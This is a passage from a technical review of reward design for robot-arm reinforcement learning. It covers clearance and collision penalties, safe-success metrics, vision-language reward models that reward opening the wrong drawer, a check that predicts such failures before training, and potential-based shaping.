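The closest observed case involves a mobile robot and a reward for being near it. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, used reinforcement learning to look for flaws in the robot's collision avoidance. The learner controlled a simulated factory worker and was trained to provoke collisions. A collision that exposed a flaw earned 100 to 200 points and ended the attempt. Otherwise, each step while the robot was moving earned $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance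 between worker and robot, so standing closer earned more.

The simulated worker often learned to collect the distance reward instead of causing a collision. It walked in front of the robot, set off the emergency stop, stepped away so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until the 30-second limit. As with the retreating arm, a small reward at every step competed with a large reward that would have ended the attempt.

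Whether this was a wrong optimum depends on how many simulation steps fit into 30 seconds. At 1.25 m, the radius of the smaller laser-scanner field, the worker earns about 0.29 points per step and would need roughly 350 such steps, with the robot moving, to match the lowest-scoring collision. If the attempt was too short for that, the worker was stuck at a local optimum.

Huck and colleagues first tried ending attempts in which the worker lingered in the scanner field, which reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. They then replaced the running total with a single reward at the end, equal to the highest risk score reached during the attempt. A near miss was worth at most 1 point, however long it lasted, and a collision at least 100. They found no reward hacking in those runs, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%. Testing with the new reward also found more collisions than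 random testing in 24 of 27 test configurations, compared with 19 for the running total.

For the pillar task, the equivalent would be a single reward based on the smallest clearance in the attempt. Retreating would earn 0.5 points from it, far less than the bonus of 10. The drawback is a sparser signal, because it wouldn't identify which step had brought the arm too close.

Arms do become passive for other reasons. In *Learning Vision-based Reactive Policies for Obstacle Avoidance* (2020), a policy that learned without a guiding controller barely reached the goal. It eventually earned more reward for gentle control than the guided policy did, and the paper suggests that it favoured small actions because they earned this reward. It also hit the obstacle less in early training because it was not heading for the goal.

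Learned constraints on behaviour, like rewards for distance from obstacles, can make a policy too cautious. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that an earlier method for learning constraints tended to restrict policies so tightly that they failed complex manipulation tasks.

*Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning* (2021) varied the penalty for nearly hitting an obstacle and measured results over 1,000 simulated attempts. Success dropped significantly once the penalty exceeded 4, the size of the chosen reward for reaching the object. A drop is expected when the penalty outweighs the reward, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether the arms retreated or failed in some other way.

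### Too little clearance

A reward that penalises only collisions produces the opposite error, because the arm then loses little reward by grazing the pillar. In one version of Hao's reward, the arm loses 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and nothing for being close to one.

Going straight through a pillar also carried only a small penalty. After the preliminary runs, Hao let the simulated arm pass through the pillars so that a collision would not end the attempt. The end-effector moves up to 5 cm per step along each axis, so it crosses a 6 cm pillar in one or two steps and loses 0.2 to 0.4 points. One extra step 20 cm from the goal loses it 0.25 points.

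Hao compared this with a reward that adds a bounded proximity penalty. Within 8 cm of a pillar, the arm pays

$$1.5\left(\frac{0.08 - \ell}{0.08}\right)^2$$

at each step. Passing at 1 cm costs about 1.15 points per step and passing at 6 cm costs about 0.09, so a detour of a few centimetres is worth an extra step or two.

For each reward, Hao trained 30 policies from different random seeds, with pillars of 30 mm radius. Each policy then attempted 50 goals at each of six pillar radii. Hao measured the safe success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the end-effector reached the goal without entering a pillar at any step.

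| Pillar radius | 30 mm | 35 mm | 40 mm | 45 mm | 50 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With proximity penalty | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 89.4% |
| Collision penalty only | 92.5% | 69.3% | 32.9% | 22.8% | 17.2% | 9.5% |

At the training radius the two rewards did equally well, within the range of chance, but policies with the proximity penalty kept an average minimum clearance of 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm for those without it. None of these policies could observe the pillars, so they followed the same paths whatever the radius, and each extra millimetre of radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. At the largest radius, 25 mm more than in training, policies with the penalty still had an average clearance of 22.9 mm. The average for those without it fell below zero at a radius of about 40 mm.

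The collision-only version also lacked the penalty for going over the top of the pillars, so Hao ran a control that restored that penalty and left out only the proximity penalty. The control did just as badly, with 7.5% safe success at the largest radius.

Letting the policy observe the pillars did not help much either. Hao trained 20 more policies per reward with the position and clearance of each pillar in the observation. Policies trained with the collision-only reward gained nothing from keeping farther from the pillars, so they still collided in 83% of attempts at the largest radius, compared with at most 1.2% for those trained with the proximity penalty.

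As an alternative to the proximity penalty, Hao tested two larger collision penalties. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 left the average clearance at 9.9 mm and safe success at the largest radius at 8.8%. A penalty of 10 gave 17.3 mm and 18.0%, and cut collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%. However, only 2 of its 10 training runs stayed above 50% safe success at the largest radius, while all 30 runs with the proximity penalty did.

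The likely reason is that a collision penalty of any size is the same at 1 mm of clearance as at 5 cm. The pillars in this simulation drift by up to 15 mm, so a path close to the surface sometimes ends in a collision. A severe penalty makes that risk worth avoiding, which may be why a few runs developed a margin. Hao did not test penalties above 10.

A reward that penalises only collisions makes grazing the pillar optimal, which is wrong if the designer wants an arm that tolerates a thicker pillar. More training might remove the remaining collisions at 30 mm, but the best path under that reward would still run along the surface. The proximity penalty adds a margin because it changes which path is best. Potential-based shaping would not have added this margin, because it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

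The margin made paths about 19% longer, at 0.57 m compared with 0.48 m. At the training radius, the arm avoided a collision but failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of attempts. These failures were concentrated at the far edge of the goal region, where the arm reached 84% of goals, compared with 98% elsewhere. The collision-only policies reached 99% in both areas. Hao did not establish the cause, but the result is a mild form of the excessive caution that an overweighted penalty would produce.

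In Hao's test, halving the weight of the proximity penalty reduced the clearance to 25 mm and raised the collision rate at the largest pillar radius to 43%. Doubling the weight lowered that rate to 1.4%, but 3 of the 10 training runs almost never reached the goal, even with the thin pillars, so safe success fell to about 55% at every radius.

Those three runs were probably stuck at a local optimum. An arm that stops 20 cm short of the goal loses 0.25 points per step for the rest of the attempt, a discounted total of about 16 points. Even at the doubled weight, the penalty for passing a pillar at 4 cm is only 0.75 points per step, and a direct attempt takes roughly ten steps. A policy that reaches the goal would therefore score higher, and training found one in the other seven runs. Introducing obstacles in stages during training is meant to address this kind of failure, but it would not help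 if the weight were so large that staying away scored best.

The main result, found with PPO, also held when Hao repeated the comparison with two other learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, using 20 runs per reward. At the largest radius, the collision-only policies had safe success rates of 2.9% for SAC and 5.1% for TD3, while those with the proximity penalty stayed above 85%. With each of these two algorithms, however, two of the 20 runs with the proximity penalty reached the goal in fewer than half of their attempts. Two other TD3 runs with this penalty failed to converge, so Hao retrained them with more frequent updates.

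These experiments are good evidence about one simulated workcell. The pillars' nominal positions never changed, the check did not cover the rest of the arm, and passing through a pillar had no physical consequences. Hao did not try varying the pillar radius during training, which might teach a margin without a proximity term. Hao also did not compare the penalty with methods that set a limit on expected cost.

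### Safe success

Hao's choice of measure, safe success, matters as much as the choice of reward. It counts an attempt only if the arm completes the task without a collision. The plain success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of attempts, because the simulated arm could pass through a pillar. A collision rate alone would favour an arm that retreats, since it never hits anything.

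A policy's success rate and safety rate don't determine how often it succeeds safely. If it completes 32% of its attempts and 76% of its attempts are safe, its safe success rate could be anywhere from 8% to 32%, depending on how many of the unsafe attempts succeed.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success and safety diverge in current VLA models. It used 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking an object from a crowded table, each with its own safety rules. Some rules forbid an event, such as toppling a neighbouring object, and others fix an order, such as closing a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rules against the simulator's state at every step and lets the attempt continue after a violation. Each attempt therefore counts as a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure.

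Without any training on these tasks, the models looked safe. They broke no rule in 78% to 83% of their attempts, but they completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues found that in half to four-fifths of the apparently safe attempts, no part of the arm ever touched an object relevant to the task. When the arm touched a relevant object, it broke a rule in 30% to 54% of attempts.

Without task-specific training, π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, never touched a relevant object in about 59 of every 100 attempts, touched one and broke a rule in about 22, and touched one without breaking any rules in about 19. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that had passed both the task check and the safety check, those numbers were about 16, 18 and 66.

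The overall violation rate is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{contact}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{contact})$$

Fine-tuning made violations less likely once the arm had made contact, for all three models with before-and-after results. But the arms also made contact much more often, so two of the models violated rules in a larger share of attempts overall. π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, violated a rule in 16.7% of attempts before fine-tuning and 23.8% after. Choosing between the two versions by violation rate alone would favour the one without fine-tuning, which could hardly do any of the tasks.

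The models' inaction was not reward hacking, because Peng and colleagues fine-tuned by imitation, with no clearance reward to exploit, and the untrained models mostly lacked the skill to begin the task. The results do show that a model can earn credit on a safety rate by doing nothing, so a safety rate would make a poor proxy reward for the same reason that uncapped clearance does.

Plain success rates had the opposite fault of counting unsafe runs as successes. Between 6% and 21% of the fine-tuned models' successes broke a safety rule. The fine-tuned versions of π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points and their safe success rates by three. The highest safe success rate was 29.8%, and on two of the six task families no model exceeded 2%.

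Studies of obstacle avoidance find a similar gap between completing a task and completing it safely. Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated arm to reach targets among ten spheres. The policy that reached the most targets reached 96% of them, but only 75% without a collision. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports 76% task success and 70% safe success for its own method in five tasks on a physical Franka arm, from a modest number of trials. Some of the methods it compared became overly conservative once a safety filter screened their actions.

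A measure of safe success is only as reliable as its safety check. Hao counted only contact with the end-effector, while Ikeshima and colleagues, in their physical trials, counted contact with any part of the arm. Policies that received obstacle distances at several points along the arm reached the goal without contact in 7 of 10 trials. Two policies that received distances only at the end-effector did so in 6 and 4 of 10, but ten trials are too few to establish a difference.

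Safe success also doesn't measure the margin. At the training radius, Hao's two rewards led to almost the same safe success, despite the fivefold difference in clearance.

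## Learned visual rewards that score the wrong behaviour highly

Many newer rewards for manipulation come from a reward model, a neural network that takes in the instruction and video of the attempt and outputs a score. One reward model can score many different tasks without sensors or code written for each. Engineers can work out from a clearance reward's formula how much an arm gains by retreating, but a reward model has no such formula to inspect, so they can only find out what it rewards by running it.

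### From video frames to a score

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model built on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The model takes an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and eight frames spread over the attempt. An extra learned token follows each frame. The network's internal state at that token depends on the instruction and all the frames so far, and small additional networks turn it into two numbers between 0 and 1, an estimate of progress and the probability that the task is complete.

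Successful demonstrations provide simple training targets. At frame $t$ of $T$, the progress target is $t/T$, and the success target is 0 until the final frame, where it is 1. Failed attempts have no obvious targets, so Liang and colleagues also train the model to pick which of two videos better fits the instruction. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, and others contain a video and a partly reversed copy of it. A third kind contains videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, and the mismatched video gets a progress target of zero. That should discourage the model from rewarding good work on the wrong task. The training set contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot body.

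The reward model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) rates a whole attempt from 1 to 5. The researchers chose a progress scale because, in three simulated tasks, policies trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure label did significantly worse. Because public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, the researchers created failures by cutting successful videos short or by pairing unchanged videos with instructions the robot had not carried out.

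The simplest way to train a policy on such a score is to give it as a single reward at the end of the attempt. Robometer instead gives a reward at every step, equal to −1 plus the predicted progress, and ends the attempt as soon as the success probability passes 0.6. If the model wrongly scores a state as a success, reaching that state therefore gives the policy a high score and also stops the negative step rewards.

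### Rewards for successes that never happened

Rewards from a vision-language model with no extra training can be very inaccurate. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to give a yes-or-no reward to a simulated arm that had to pick up a nut and put it in place. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful when the arm had only picked up the nut, and it sometimes missed real successes. As with the hand in front of the camera, doing the real task would have added little or nothing to the policy's reward.

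Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training starts. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and they keep the one that produces the best labels for clips from 3 to 10 demonstrations. Avoiding false successes counts 100 times as much as recognising true ones, so an instruction that never gives any reward scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. They repeat the search from several starting points to avoid settling on such an instruction. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with other vision-language rewards across a range of simulated tasks. However, the clips are all beginnings of successful demonstrations, so they include plenty of unfinished attempts but none in which the arm performs the right action on the wrong object.

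An engineer would quickly notice the failure with the nut, because the success rate stays at zero. But a reward model can also go wrong while the success rate improves.

### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm faces a cabinet with the instruction "open the middle drawer", while the drawer above is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the arm makes little progress at anything. The simulator supplies the drawer positions, but Robometer receives only the camera frames.

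Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy trained by imitation and fine-tuned it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the only reward. A control run used the same starting policy, algorithm and budget, but its reward came from the simulator. That reward was the middle drawer's final opening as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. They then tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds.

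| Policy | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Trained on Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Trained on RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Trained on simulator completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the completion runs. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra failures.

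Judged by success rate alone, the policy improved from 17% to 27%. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, points out that a better policy does not prove that the reward measures progress faithfully. The problem was visible here only because Luo and colleagues counted wrong-object failures separately and had the completion runs for comparison.

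They also repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and starting policy, and compared each seed before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mainly made the arm open a drawer more often, and it was frequently the wrong drawer.

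The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials per condition, with no further training on the robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the completion-trained policies in 10.0% and the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%. The gap between the two trained groups is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with completion training and to 17.5% with Robometer training, but 120 trials are too few to firmly establish gains of that size.

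### Why above-average failures become more common

Training made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, even though Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures. The mathematics of a simplified version of the training accounts for both increases.

Suppose training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected score minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy $\pi_0$, which serves as the reference:

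$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the score of a whole rollout, $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces that rollout, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Now define a reweighted version of the starting policy:

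$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\right]$$

Solving this for $r(\tau)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The best policy therefore produces the same rollouts as before, but with each one's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

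The share of any outcome $c$, such as "opened the wrong drawer", changes accordingly. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the new share is approximately

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right]$$

An outcome grows if its average score is higher than the average over all rollouts. It doesn't have to outscore success.

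On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. As a rough illustration, if every rollout received the average score for its outcome and $\beta$ were 0.5, the weights would be 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-object failures and 1.4 for other failures. After rescaling, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of rollouts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. At this $\beta$, the 0.03 gap between successes and wrong-object failures makes almost no difference.

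Luo and colleagues did the full calculation, using the 512 individual scores and choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in score from training. For Robometer, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For the completion reward, it predicted 14.3 points more success and 2.5 points fewer wrong-object failures, but success rose by 14.5 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9. The formula predicts the main pattern correctly but underestimates wrong-object failures in both cases. It can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas fine-tuning also creates new ones, and PPO doesn't solve the simplified problem exactly. A larger $\beta$ would slow the growth of wrong-object failures but would not reverse it.

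With a weak penalty, the highest individual scores dominate. Luo and colleagues tested this case by freezing the diffusion policy and training only the choice among 24 fixed starting noise sequences. In one run trained on Robometer's score, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Training the same choice on task completion in the simulator gave 54 successes, which shows that good sequences were available. Robometer gave the policy that opened the wrong drawer a higher average score (0.79) than the policy that succeeded (0.62), so this was clearly a wrong optimum.

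The policies in the main experiment became more successful overall, so they would not count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the true return to fall below that of the starting policy. They would count if the designer's true return also included a large enough penalty for opening a drawer that nobody asked for. The selector experiment suggests that stronger optimisation could eventually have reduced success too, and the usual check would then have caught the problem.

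### An accuracy figure that hides the problem

Before training on a reward model, engineers usually check that it can separate successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

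The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1 - \lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 of these and 352 others, so $\lambda$ = 0.17, and

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76, because the many attempts in which little happened dominated the average and were easy to recognise as failures. Those attempts also lowered the mean score enough that wrong-object failures scored above it.

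Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos correlated strongly with the success of policies trained with it (r = 0.83), and concluded that this accuracy is a good predictor of how well training will go. The drawer results are consistent with this correlation, because success rose there too. But they also show that a reward model can be accurate on average and still misjudge a particular failure that is uncommon in the test videos but becomes common during training.

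Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos under different instructions to find out what Robometer had failed to detect. With "pick up the cup", the scores of drawer-opening attempts dropped to between 0.01 and 0.02, so the model responds to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, at 4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one did not help, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

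Robometer's training included videos with mismatched instructions. The model could probably detect many of these mismatches from the kind of action alone, so it would have learned little from them about which of several similar objects an instruction refers to.

### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so an engineer can use it to test a reward model before training. The engineer runs the policy, labels each outcome, scores the videos, and checks whether wrong-object failures score higher than the rollouts they would replace. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 labelled rollouts for this, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. On a physical robot, a person could label the rollouts by watching the videos. When Luo and colleagues scored real videos of the starting policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared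 with 0.10 for all trials, which would have been a clear warning.

Luo and colleagues tested the idea most severely on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whether it was the target or the decoy. Learning to prefer one position would therefore replace target stacks with decoy stacks or the reverse, so those were the two outcomes to compare. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks from the second position. Before training, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three placements.

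| Placement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before Robometer training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on true task success instead of Robometer's reward eliminated decoy stacks, so the task was learnable. In the other two, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. The third placement is the most informative because it has the near-red decoy in the same position that led to decoy stacks in the first. However, Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low. The policy chose one position for both colours, and the target's position scored higher on average across the two.

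The check was right in all nine studies, including the drawer experiments and the repair described below, and seven of the nine results were predicted before training. However, using it requires knowing which outcomes compete. In the second placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all rollouts 0.34, so comparing the decoys with the overall mean would have raised a false alarm. Luo and colleagues knew that their policy chose by position, but an engineer with a less familiar policy would first have to find out how it chooses.

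Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings tested with frozen policies, which covered both tasks and included an older image-and-language reward called LIV. The 11 included all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV.

### Putting the other objects back

In a wrong-object failure, the robot earns its score by moving something that the instruction did not mention. Luo and colleagues therefore removed that movement from the video. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames and put every unnamed object back where it had started, leaving the robot and the named object unchanged. They then rendered the frames again and gave them to the same Robometer model. If the arm had pulled the upper drawer, for example, the new frames show the arm moving while that drawer stays still.

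On the starting policy's rollouts, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, and left successes almost unchanged at 0.61. The check now predicted no increase. Three training runs on the drawer task then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on simulator completion. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. (These trials took place after the others, so the two sets were not interleaved.)

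Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement must come from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. In 85 of the original 88 successes, the policy had moved another drawer by at least 1 mm.

The repaired policies also scored well on the original reward, Robometer. In the drawer task, their average Robometer score rose by 0.127, compared with 0.137 for the policies trained directly on Robometer, a difference well within the margin of error. At this level of training, a policy could score highly without opening the wrong drawer.

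The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore any moment of an attempt and move objects individually. It therefore suits training in simulation followed by use on a real robot, as in this study. It would not work directly for training on hardware, where earlier moments of an attempt cannot be recreated and filmed again with a drawer moved back. Someone also has to decide which objects the instruction covers. If the robot must move a box aside to reach a cup, putting the box back would hide a necessary step and might leave the arm passing through the box.

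The reset removes the reward for disturbing other objects, but it also prevents the reward from penalising damage to them. If the arm knocks over an unnamed glass, the frame being scored still shows the glass standing. In the drawer task, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, still rose by 4.7 points, close to the 5.0-point rise with completion training.

### Robometer compared with RoboReward

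Liang and colleagues had already found this kind of error in RoboReward. They used Robometer and RoboReward separately to improve Physical Intelligence's π0 model on a physical Franka arm, which had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. They froze π0 and trained only the selection of the noise from which it generates actions. After about 40 minutes of robot time, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

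RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up something other than the bowl, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. During training, 45 of the 51 successes it reported were false, while all 18 that Robometer reported were true. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, but training with RoboReward left it at 20%, because RoboReward counted corn dropped near the pot as a success and the robot then moved on to the lid.

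Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 85% and 55% could partly be luck. The gap in false successes is much harder to explain by luck. The comparison also used RoboReward to score attempts still in progress and treated any 5 out of 5 as completion, which Lee and colleagues had not designed it for. Robometer's 85% success rate means that at most 15% of its trials could have been wrong-object failures.

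With the same threshold of 0.6, the same model made no false positives with the bowl but passed 89% of wrong-object failures in one set of drawer attempts, where it passed only 73% of the successes. This is most likely because a bowl looks different from its neighbours, whereas the drawers of a cabinet differ mainly in position. Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models have known weaknesses with spatial references. A reward model that works well on one task can therefore still need checking on the next, even with the same robot.

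### Data on bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models make such mistakes because they have seen too few failures. Most public robot datasets keep good demonstrations and discard the rest, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn to tell a bad attempt from a good one that looks similar. Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to release their failed, clumsy and even dangerous rollouts.

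Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on data from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robot policies and score the results. For pairs of rollouts of the same task, they checked how often each model gave the higher reward to the rollout that the human evaluator preferred. On picking and placing, the models matched the human preference on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched it on only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video from the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

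Tian and colleagues then showed examples of failure to one of the models, GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved only when the examples also included a reward for every time step, and then by about 10%. They had GVL generate ten versions of these rewards for a pair of rollouts and kept one that agreed with the human preference.

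This supports a narrower claim than the one they make. They tested the effect of failure data on only one model, through prompting, and trained no policy on the improved scores. The failure descriptions came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, so the benefit might be smaller on a new task. Their measure adds up rewards over a whole video, which could favour a slow failure over a quick success if the videos differ in length. Agreement over all pairs is an average, like AUROC, so it could improve while a model still rewarded one damaging kind of failure.

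Liang and colleagues tested this more directly by training Robometer with and without failed attempts. On robots and scenes outside its training data, adding failures raised the model's rank agreement with the true quality of attempts from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In simulation, the same change raised it from 0.74 to 0.92, and policies trained on the resulting reward learned faster in both tasks tested. Yet the version that rewarded the wrong drawer had been trained with failures. Adding failures helped in general, but the training data evidently had too few examples of this mistake. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot performs the requested action on a different object in the same scene.

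Their control experiment is perhaps the best evidence that it matters which failures a reward model is trained on. They trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts with outcome labels from the simulator. Many of the attempts came from policies already optimised against a learned reward, so the data contained the sort of mistakes that such training produces. In the second drawer layout, training policies on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures, whereas training on Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no measurable further benefit. However, the classifier works only for that task, and the main reason to use a general reward model is to avoid collecting new labels for every task.

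Collecting failures on real robots is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers are likely to keep creating some artificially. Zhang and colleagues warn that artificial failures must be physically plausible, or they may introduce new flaws for a policy to exploit. Some failures may also be hard to learn from video. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no access to contact forces or grip stability, so it can miss a problem until it becomes visible. In response to this kind of objection, Tian and colleagues argue that human evaluators don't feel the forces either, yet still notice failures that the models reward.

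## Dense rewards tied to task success

A sparse success reward usually has the right optimum but gives an untrained policy almost no signal. Dense rewards give plenty of signal but can favour the wrong behaviour, as clearance rewards and visual reward models show. Several methods keep the success reward and add a dense reward designed not to outweigh it.

### Potential-based shaping

In the oldest of these methods, the designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, which should be higher in more promising states. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus

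$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The robot gains when it moves to a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this extra reward never changes which policy is best.

The proof adds up the extra reward over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

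Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum therefore telescopes to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot has not yet acted in $s_0$, so this amount is the same on average for every policy:

$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

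All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. If the underlying reward is the true one, the shaped reward is therefore unhackable even under the strict definition by Skalse and colleagues.

In the pillar task, suppose the potential is the arm's clearance, the discount factor is 1, and the arm starts 0.20 m from the nearest pillar. Backing away to 0.50 m adds 0.30 points in total, however long the arm stays there, instead of the 50 points it earned when every step rewarded clearance. When the potential drops to zero at the end, the arm loses 0.50 points, which brings its total to −0.20. An arm that reaches the goal gets the same −0.20 from the shaping term, plus its bonus.

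Potential-based shaping also removes the reward for moving back and forth. Hao's progress term does not penalise retreats, so the shuttling arm in the earlier example gained 0.5 points on each approach. If the term also subtracted points for retreats, it would be potential-based (with no discounting), and the arm would lose those 0.5 points on the way back. Ng and colleagues traced several known faults in shaped rewards to terms that were not potential-based. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

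### Why the potential must be zero at the end

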